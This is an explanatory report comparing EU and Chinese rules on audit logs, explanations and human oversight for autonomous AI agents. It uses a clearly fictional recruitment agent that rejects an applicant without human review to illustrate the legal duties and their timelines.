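# Audit trails, explanations and human oversight of autonomous AI systems: what EU and Chinese rules require

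## What are AI agents, logs, explanations and human oversight?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions and carries them out through external tools, with little human involvement along the way. For example, a chatbot can draft a rejection letter, while an agent can also look up the applicant's address and send the letter. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write software and screen job applications. The European Union and China both require certain AI systems to keep records of what they do and to allow people to supervise and stop them. The companies behind these systems must also be able to explain particular decisions.

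*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, nor its accompanying draft technical standards use "agent" as a legal category. The Act regulates AI systems, whatever their design, and an agent is one kind of AI system. The paper identifies five working features of agents: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call outside software, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things in the world (such as by sending an email or altering a database entry) and adjust their plans in light of the results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) makes a similar distinction for recruitment software. Under its definition, a program that puts every CV through the same fixed sequence of modules is not an agent, no matter how many language models it contains, because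 nothing it finds along the way changes its next step.

### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists three other components. Instructions set the agent's role and limits. Tools connect it to databases, files, web pages, calendars or email. Memory stores facts and earlier exchanges for later use.

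The model can do little alone. *Phronix* (2026) explains that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. It also samples each answer afresh, so the same input can produce different outputs. Continuity comes from the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the relevant memories and a list of available tools, and passes it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for another program to do something. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the task ends.

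The model never contacts the mail server itself. It outputs a request to send a letter, and ordinary software sends it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) centres its review on this step, because this is where a plan turns into an effect on somebody and where software can still check, record or block the action. The review also separates authentication from authorisation, which careless designs confuse. Authentication establishes which agent is calling, while authorisation determines whether it may take this particular action, for this task and on this person's behalf. An agent can hold a valid password to the mail system and still have no authority to send a given letter.

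Zhao and Wei distinguish four levels of permission for an agent: observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, and execute it. An approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person to allow an action, separates preparing from executing. Of the 40 works on recruitment AI that they coded, 27 describe systems that go no further than recommending and two describe systems that execute. None establishes that software can safely make the final employment decision. Zhao and Wei chose the works to illustrate the field, so the counts don't show what employers have installed. Companies sometimes move a gate after launch. For example, the job site Indeed offered job seekers a feature that submitted applications automatically, then paused that mode, citing feedback, and kept the one in which people review each draft first.

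Larger tasks often involve several agents. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or a simpler program, divides the task among sub-agents and combines their results. Each sub-agent may have its own instructions, memory and passwords. Surapani and colleagues warn that with every handover, authority can depart from what the person at the top delegated.

### A rejection at 02:14

The companies and the applicant in this example are fictional. Corvane supplies a language model. Shortlane builds a recruitment agent on that model and sells it. Maasvliet, a pump manufacturer with offices in Rotterdam and Suzhou, uses the agent to fill vacancies in both cities. Ines Duarte applies for a technician's job in Rotterdam. In the AI Act's vocabulary Shortlane is the provider of the agent, because it developed the system and markets it under its own name, and Maasvliet is the deployer, because it uses the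 system in its business. Her application goes through the agent like this:

1. **02:09.** The application arrives. The harness starts the orchestrator with Shortlane's instructions, Maasvliet's criteria for the job and a list of tools.
2. **02:10.** The model outputs a request to open the CV. The harness checks the permission, opens the file and adds its text to the prompt.
3. **02:11.** The model outputs a request to search for the applicant's public profiles. The search returns a page about an Ines Duarte who left the trade in 2023.
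4. **02:12.** The orchestrator passes the CV and the page to a sub-agent that scores applicants. The sub-agent returns 5.4 out of 10 and a two-sentence summary.
5. **02:13.** Maasvliet has set a cut-off of 6. The orchestrator ranks Duarte below it, and the model drafts a rejection.
6. **02:14.** The model outputs a request to send the letter. The agent has permission to email applicants, so the harness sends it and marks the application closed.

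Had she scored above 6, the agent would have opened the recruiters' calendar and booked an interview.

Nobody who handles the vacancy is awake at 02:14, but people shaped the outcome weeks earlier. Somebody at Maasvliet wrote the criteria, somebody chose 6, and somebody let the agent send letters without an approval gate. They made these decisions about applicants in general, and no one considered Duarte individually at any point. It is also quite possible that the page from step 3 concerns a different woman with the same name. Zhao and Wei list merging two people into one among the failures that come with tool-using agents.

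Each function in the example has a real counterpart. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews through a calendar and draft rejection emails. According to Zhao and Wei, the Chinese recruitment company Tongdao Liepin reports agents that search for candidates, communicate with them and support interviews. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who worked with a bank's compliance and software teams, describe a more cautious design in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Their system extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers, scores it against the job description and produces a shortlist, from which human recruiters decide. Maasvliet's agent skips this human decision for all candidates below the cut-off.

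In an American lawsuit, Derek Mobley alleged that he applied for a job through the software company Workday's platform at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The U.S. District Court, N.D. California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), held that rejection emails in the middle of the night supported a plausible inference that software had made the decision. The judge has to take the allegations as true at that stage of a case, so the ruling establishes nothing about how Workday's tools worked. The case was still running in March 2026, when the court issued a further order that Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, reads as changing very little. Mobley's complaint relied on the timing of the rejection and on Workday's own website, which is about all an outsider can see, because the companies hold the records of what the software did.

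### Three separate duties

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. An audit trail is a set of logs and related documents complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. An explanation is an account, given to someone entitled to it, of why a particular decision came out as it did. Human oversight is the ability of named people to understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system in use. The AI Act covers record-keeping, human oversight and the affected person's right to an explanation in three different articles. An investigator may want the log months later, while Duarte wants the explanation this week and Maasvliet's recruiters need oversight while the agent is running.

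A company can do one of these well and still fall short on the others. Shortlane's log, for example, could record all six steps above to the millisecond, with the CV, the web page and every prompt attached. That would prove that the scoring sub-agent returned 5.4, but nobody could learn from it why the score was 5.4 and not 6.1.

The campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms in early 2026 and reported the results in *Humanless Resources*. One platform, Talenteria, kept video recordings and transcripts of interviews conducted by an AI interviewer, and both platforms displayed written summaries of how each candidate matched the job. But the testers found no explanation of how CVs or answers were scored. When they submitted the same CV to ten identical legal officer vacancies on Talenteria, the scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. On the other platform,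 Manatal, a candidate's score rose from 60% to 70% when the testers added proficiency in a United Nations language to the job criteria, although the CV listed no language qualifications. This was a small test on free trial accounts, and Talenteria replied that it had since changed its models and scoring logic. But the range of scores in the Talenteria test means that the same person could pass or fail a cut-off of 6 by chance, even if the log recorded every result accurately.

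Suppose that Maasvliet writes to Duarte the next morning and tells her that the agent marked her down because a public profile showed she had left the trade. This is a good explanation because it is specific, and she can see at once that the profile belongs to someone else. But she can't correct the decision herself. Someone at Maasvliet must have both the authority to reopen the application and a reason to do so. Recruiters can face a milder version of the same problem. When Privacy International ran its test, a recruiter on Talenteria could read the software's reasons and move a candidate from the "reject" folder to the "accept" folder, but could not change the low score, which would stay on file for the next recruiter to see. Talenteria has since added an override.

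Maasvliet's recruiters have a stop button, but the dashboard they check at nine in the morning reads "140 applications processed, 9 interviews booked", which gives them no reason to press it. Privacy International's test of the platform Talenteria found an error that such a dashboard would hide. The testers set the platform to reject everyone who scored below 6. Every test candidate for a technologist's job scored below 6, but the platform filed only two of them as rejected, both with 2.83, and did not reject others with the same score. A recruiter who opened the reject folder would have seen two correct rejections and no sign that the filter had failed on the rest.

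In practice, the duties depend on one another. Whoever writes to Duarte needs the log to find out that the web page played a part, and a recruiter who wants to intervene in time needs much the same information while the agent is still working. Surapani and colleagues argue that the person in charge should be able to delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while it is running and contest the result afterwards.

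### How EU and Chinese law are layered

EU legal instruments differ in force. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, is a regulation, and so is the AI Act, whose main duties for recruitment systems are due to apply from December 2027. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the means. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, gives the example of the working-time directive, which sets mandatory rest periods that each country then writes into its own law. Recommendations and opinions are not binding. The European Commission's guidelines on how to read a regulation are not binding either, but a company that ignores them takes a risk, since regulators will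 probably follow them. European standards bodies write harmonised technical standards at the Commission's request, and companies may choose whether to use them. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as still a working draft. Punzi and colleagues support putting the core duties in binding law because voluntary principles left companies wide discretion and risked uneven protection.

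China's hierarchy rests on the National People's Congress, *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which divides lawmaking power among state bodies and ranks the norms they produce, as NPC Observer explains in *NPC 2023* (2023). Statutes passed by the national legislature or its standing committee rank above administrative regulations issued by the State Council, the central government. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since 2021, is a statute. Below these are rules made by individual ministries and agencies, usually titled "measures" or "provisions". These rules are also binding, and they contain much of China's detailed regulation of online services, including the labour ministry's provisions on online recruitment. Departments also issue notices and opinions, which the Legislation Law does not treat as legislation. Some give concrete instructions.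 For example, Zhao and Wei cite a December 2025 notice in which five departments told online platforms to verify recruitment advertisements and preserve evidence. Others mainly set policy, such as the opinions on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online and AI services, issued with two other bodies in May 2026. Chinese national standards are a further layer, marked "GB" if mandatory and "GB/T" if recommended.

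## Which autonomous systems do the EU rules cover, and from when?

The Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), first added the term "Agentic AI" to the AI Act in July 2026. The term appears only in a list of codes that outside assessment bodies use to state which technologies they are competent to examine. The code creates no duties for a company that builds an agent.

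The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Software that plans and calls tools easily meets this definition.

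The main duties, including logging under Article 12 and human oversight under Article 14, apply to high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on how autonomous it is. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind for the system, judged from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A program that only scores CVs is therefore subject to the main duties, while an agent that can delete a company's production database may not be.

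The Act binds any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices, so Shortlane could not avoid it by moving abroad. It also binds deployers established in the EU, and those elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. It is less clear whether the Act covers Maasvliet's hiring in Suzhou. Because the Act applies to deployers established in the EU regardless of where applicants live, a Dutch company that runs the agent for its Chinese vacancies may be bound for those too. A separate Chinese subsidiary that hires only for itself in China probably would not be.

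### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), the product route, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component by excluding AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an agent that reorders supplies for a hospital scanner is not a safety component, but one that limits the radiation dose is.

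Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. Point 4(a), for example, covers recruitment, including targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can add to it under certain conditions.

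Articles 12 to 14, on logging, transparency and oversight, do not apply directly to many of the most obviously dangerous autonomous machines, even though these machines are high-risk under the product route. Section B of Annex I lists the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and some other products, which have their own approval systems. Under Article 2(2), only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to these products. EU lawmakers chose to introduce equivalent requirements through the sector laws instead. In aviation, for instance, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components.

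The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including record-keeping and oversight. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028. If Maasvliet built an AI safety function into one of its pumps, it would find its duties in the Machinery Regulation. Duties may also shrink for products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 in those cases.

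### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with an Annex III use can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it does at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Such a system is exempt because it is not considered to materially influence the decision.

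The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed official interpretation of these conditions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gave 23 July as the end of the consultation. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December, so anything below that relies on the draft may change. Any ruling by the EU's Court of Justice would take precedence even over the final guidelines, because only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

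The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. It treats sorting school applications by the grade applied for as a procedural task, but not labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", because the label contains a judgement. Software that gives an official the relevant legal provisions counts as preparing an assessment, but software that recommends an outcome in the case does not.

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Predicting how well people will do a job is profiling, but grouping them by age or height is not necessarily. The rule applies no matter whose data the system evaluates. The Commission's examples include a tool that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies and evaluates the recruiters who held the interviews. The tool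 is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. National market surveillance authorities can reopen the assessment, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules.

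### What the draft guidelines mean for agents

Under the draft, several AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person count as one system, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into parts that each look harmless. The European Commission expressly applies this to agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

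A later paragraph in the draft is less careful. It denies the exemption to a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", but omits the condition about a shared high-risk purpose and refers back to a paragraph on a different subject. Read literally, it would deny the exemption to an interview scheduler as soon as an agent called it, even if the agent assessed nobody. This is probably a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the draft keeps the exemption for functions that are genuinely separable and feed nothing into the assessment of a case. The final version should clarify this wording, since it affects anyone who sells tools for agents.

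Human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status either. Classification depends on a system's purpose, and an approval gate doesn't change the purpose of a CV-ranking agent. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, so a provider can't cite it as grounds for exemption. It can help only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. The bank system that Punzi and colleagues described, where recruiters decide from a shortlist, would therefore be high-risk, like Shortlane's agent. In the Commission's example of a ranking tool, recruiters may override every recommendation, but the tool is still high-risk because they start from its scores.

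The most contestable part of the draft concerns general-purpose products. DLA Piper reports that organisations regularly ask whether assistants such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot are high-risk simply because a user could give them a high-risk task. The European Commission says it depends on how the provider presents the product. If the provider describes it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the product ranking job applicants.

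This fits poorly with the Act's definitions. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside it. The draft treats some foreseeable uses as part of the intended purpose because the provider did not rule them out. There is a good reason for this, since otherwise a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by selling an agent for "any office task" without mentioning recruitment. But a court could hold that not mentioning a use is different from intending it. For now, a provider that wants to stay outside the high-risk category should genuinely exclude the listed uses in all its materials. A customer that uses such a product for a high-risk purpose may itself take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

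### Recruitment, coding and customer-service agents

Shortlane's agent is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as its example of high-risk AI in employment. Several of the agent's functions would be exempt if Shortlane sold them separately, because the draft exempts software that organises the information in CVs, schedules interviews or acknowledges applications. But the agent that rejected Ines Duarte also evaluated her, by scoring her and ranking her below a cut-off. Its web search at 02:11 resembles another of the Commission's high-risk examples, a background-check tool that gathers online information about applicants and flags problems such as unexplained employment gaps. Both functions profile her, so the agent as a whole does not qualify for an exemption.

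A coding agent that writes, tests and installs software is normally not high-risk, even if it works unsupervised for days and can take down its owner's website, because Annex III does not list software development. It becomes high-risk if the provider intends it as a safety component of an electricity grid, for instance, or if it starts to manage the people around it in certain ways. An agent that assigns bugs to human programmers would be high-risk if it gave the interesting ones to those who responded fastest in the past. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour, and the European Commission counts responsiveness and performance ratings as such behaviour. Allocating bugs by who is available that day is outside the category.

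A customer-service agent that tracks parcels and issues refunds is not high-risk either. A bank's agent that assesses a consumer's creditworthiness and an insurer's agent that sets an individual's price for life or health cover are both high-risk. So is an agent that recognises emotions from biometric data, such as one that infers from a caller's voice that she is angry. Inferring her anger from the words she types does not make an agent high-risk on this ground, because those words are not biometric data. Using the voice software on the company's own call-centre staff is generally prohibited, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

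Providers and deployers of agents outside the high-risk category still have some duties. Article 50 requires that people be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, shortly before the article began to apply (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers and deployers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, but since the Omnibus they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Neither duty requires a parcel company to keep logs of what its agent did.

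### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of generated content by systems already sold before August 2026 |
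| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that selling a single unit before that date is enough to exempt the whole type and model. If Shortlane sells its agent to one EU customer in 2026, it can still sell the same design to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. The rule also covers deployers such as Maasvliet. The only exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Commission's draft guidelines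 still give this rule's old cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus has replaced.

How much this helps the maker of an agent depends on what counts as a significant change, which the Omnibus doesn't define. Agents rarely stay the same for long. Shortlane may have to replace Corvane's model when Corvane retires it, and customers will ask for new tools. Correcting a typo in the instructions surely isn't a significant change. If an agent that previously only made recommendations is allowed, in January 2028, to reject applicants without a recruiter's approval, that looks like a significant change. Switching to a newer model with the same tools and instructions could be argued either way.

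The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 50 is outside those sections and has applied since August 2026. Articles 72 (monitoring systems after sale), 73 (reporting serious incidents) and 86 (the right to an explanation) are also outside them and, going by the wording of Article 113, have applied since then too.

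These three provisions probably have little effect yet. All three concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of older, unchanged high-risk systems from the whole Act, not just Chapter III. The timetable also suggests a delayed effect, since the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin, to publish guidance on the monitoring plans required by Article 72. Duarte could argue that Article 86 already entitles her to an explanation, but she would be unwise to rely on it alone, and her rights under the GDPR do not depend on any of these dates.

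### The missing standards

The reasons for the postponement included late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

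Without a cited standard, a provider has to make its own case that, for example, its logs are good enough. So far the Official Journal has cited only one standard, EN 18286:2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The standard covers quality management, meaning the provider's internal procedures, and gives Shortlane no presumption that its logging or human oversight complies.

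The most important standard for those duties is prEN 18229-1, where "pr" marks a draft. An earlier version, listed by the Serbian standards institute ISS, covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, but the committee has since split it. The draft in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went to the national standards bodies for comment in May, is titled "Part 1: Logging". According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is meant for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which costs at least €105.20 to read and on which the German institute closed public comments on 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

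Access to the drafting process is also disputed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these organisations develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because private bodies write the standards that will in practice decide much of what the Act's general wording requires.

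After the comment stage, the committee still has to revise each draft, the national members have to approve it, and the Commission has to cite it. A related international draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, indicates how long this can take. It went out for comment in November 2025, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists its expected publication date as 14 June 2027. Publication on that date would leave Shortlane less than six months to build the standard into a new recruitment agent before the duties apply.

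## Which Chinese rules apply to AI agents, and how binding are they?

China has no counterpart to the AI Act, and none of its binding rules deals specifically with AI agents. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the duties of companies that run agents are scattered across existing regulations. Some come from general statutes on networks and data, others from measures on particular technologies such as recommendation algorithms. In May 2026 three Chinese authorities published the Agent Opinions, a policy document devoted to agents that gives companies no new legal duties.

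### Statutes on networks, data and personal information

Three statutes apply to almost any agent that a company uses in China, even if nobody outside the company can reach it.

The Cybersecurity Law binds anyone who runs a network, which in practice includes most companies with a computer system. Among other duties, they must keep network logs. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added Article 20, on AI. Legal 500 explains that this article requires the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision, but contains no detailed duties for companies. Maasvliet therefore could not breach Article 20, although it is binding law.

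The Data Security Law covers data handling in general. Its strictest rules apply to "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the public interest if it leaked. Job applications to a pump manufacturer probably don't qualify.

The PIPL matters most for a recruitment agent, because CVs, web profiles and scores are all personal information. The law applies to organisations that handle such information in China, and to those abroad that analyse or assess the behaviour of people in China. Maasvliet therefore probably could not avoid the law by running the agent for its Suzhou vacancies from Rotterdam. Article 24, on automated decisions, includes a right to an explanation.

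### Departmental measures on AI

Six sets of departmental measures on AI have come into force since 2022. The CAC issued most of them, often together with other departments. The measures are binding, but each covers only a particular technology or activity.

| Measures on | In force since | What brings a company within them | Do they reach an internal agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Using algorithms to select, rank or generate information for users of an online service | Usually not |
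| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video in an online service, or supplying the technology for this | Usually not |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Offering AI-generated content to the public in China | No |
| Content labelling | 1 September 2025 | Running an online service that one of the three sets above covers, or distributing AI-generated content | Usually not |
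| AI ethics review | March 2026 | Carrying out AI research and development that may pose ethical risks | Possibly |
| Human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | Offering the public continuing emotional interaction with a simulated personality | No |

The rules on recommendation algorithms cover more than recommendation. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists the five types of algorithm the rules cover: generation, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and scheduling and decision-making. A recruitment agent does most of these things. But the rules apply only to companies that use such algorithms to send information to users over the internet. They cover a job site that ranks vacancies for job seekers, but probably not an employer that ranks CVs for its own recruiters.

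The best-known duty in these measures, filing an algorithm with the CAC, has an even narrower scope: services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", such as forums, chat groups and short-video apps. It does not cover an internal agent that orders spare parts, which has neither characteristic.

China's generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they expressly cover foreign providers that serve the Chinese public. An agent that summarises reports for a company's engineers is not covered, but a customer-service agent on a public website probably is, even if the company considers it a back-office tool.

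The measures on human-like interaction are much narrower. They cover AI companions and similar services, and expressly exclude customer service, work assistants and other services without continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins, the measures probably don't cover internal use either.

Ethics review, by contrast, starts with development, so it can cover an agent that the public never uses. Universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI must set up an ethics committee, which reviews most projects itself. Outside experts must also review three categories: human-machine systems that strongly influence behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can mobilise public opinion or influence social values; and highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk.

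The last category in these measures comes closest to regulating autonomy itself. A company developing an agent that controls a chemical plant without supervision would probably need the expert review. Shortlane probably would not, however autonomous its agent became, because rejecting job applicants does not endanger their safety or health in the relevant sense.

The EU and Chinese approaches can therefore give opposite results. Under the AI Act, an agent that scores CVs is high-risk because of its purpose, even if only three recruiters see the scores. Most Chinese measures depend on the technology and on whether a company offers it to others online, so the same agent can fall outside nearly all of them. An entertainment chatbot with no high-risk purpose in the EU may need a filing in China.

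Regulators enforce these measures. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those whose providers had skipped a required filing or failed to label generated content. The first phase led to action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

### The Agent Opinions of May 2026

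The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Agent Opinions on 8 May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the document defines agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Unlike the AI Act, it treats agents as a separate category. Shortlane's recruitment agent meets the definition.

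Much of the document is about promoting agents. It identifies 19 areas of use, from farming and tourism to courts and scientific research, and calls for open-source tools, agent software stores and pilot projects. It also serves an existing government target of more than 70% adoption of agents, intelligent devices and similar applications by 2027. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full English translation, summarises the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

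The safety part covers privacy, cyberattacks, the supply chain and the limits of an agent's authority, including which decisions an agent may take alone. It also proposes exploring blockchain and other technologies to make agents' behaviour traceable in important uses.

Paragraph 11 sets out a scheme with two tiers, based on where an agent works and what effects it could have:

- **Sensitive sectors and key industries.** The CAC and the relevant sector regulators are to decide which uses are permissible. They are also to introduce measures such as filing, testing and product recalls.
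- **Lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work.** Companies are to assess their own compliance and report information. Platforms and industry bodies are to do much of the supervision.

The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. Healthcare, transport, media and public security may be among them, since paragraph 3 supports mandatory standards there. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment for agents in finance and the courts. But many agents do not clearly fit either description. For example, an agent that decides which tenants get a flat does a kind of office work, but its mistakes could leave someone without a home.

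### Are the Agent Opinions binding?

As opinions, they are not legislation, and their text gives companies no concrete instructions either.

Under paragraph 11, regulators must set up filing, testing and recalls. The paragraph does not require any company to file anything, or specify which agents a company would have to file, with whom or by when. Regulators must also act "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so they need a legal basis from elsewhere to order a recall.

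The Chinese wording is also typical of instructions to officials. In the opening paragraphs, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, many sentences have no subject and begin with verbs such as 加强 ("strengthen") and 支持 ("support"). The strongest phrase there is 底线要求 ("bottom-line requirements"), which is applied to the safety, reliability and trustworthiness of agents. The document provides no test of reliability and no penalty for unreliable agents, although the phrase sounds like a legal duty. The provisions on companies mostly use verbs such as "encourage" and "guide".

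The final part of the Opinions instructs the three issuing bodies to refine supporting policies. A CAC official promised the same when journalists asked how the authorities would implement the Opinions. Neither the Opinions nor the official's answers give a start date for companies' duties.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the authorities adopted the measures on human-like interaction on 10 April and that they entered into force on 15 July 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms the July date. Some commentaries mistakenly call the Opinions enforceable from that date.

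The Agent Opinions and the human-like measures are easy to confuse. The three bodies that issued the Opinions also took part in issuing the measures, less than a month earlier. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao presents AI agents and human-like AI as two of three regulatory developments that China introduced in July 2026, although the Opinions date from May. She does not call the Opinions enforceable, but a reader could easily take July as the start date for both.

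The Opinions show where the CAC and its partners intend to use their existing powers, so a company that expects to sell medical agents in China has strong reason to take them into account. But a regulator that wanted to punish such a company today would have to show a breach of some other rule.

### What regulators have done since May

As of early December 2026, Chinese regulators appear not to have issued a binding measure to implement the two tiers, but they have published several documents on narrower subjects. In June the financial regulator issued guiding opinions on the safe development and use of AI in banking and insurance, according to the June issue of 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026). This is a step towards separate rules for a sensitive sector, though again in the form of opinions. In September a national standards committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework,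 according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Legal 500 describes earlier versions of the framework as influential but not legally binding.

The most ambitious proposal is a revision of the *Measures on Internet Information Services*. Despite their title, they are an administrative regulation, so they rank above the departmental measures on AI. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the revision would expand them from 27 articles to 94. The CAC published the draft on 3 July, and the consultation ended on 2 August.

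The draft text in 卢's *《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) would require anyone providing internet information services in China to get approval from the telecommunications authority. Services would also have to meet mandatory national standards. A new section on "intelligent information services" would require providers to manage and label AI-generated content. Wang Limei, a law professor quoted in 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), counts agents among the forms that internet services now take, so the approval requirement could cover agents that companies offer online. Purely internal agents would probably fall outside the draft, because it covers information services provided over the internet.

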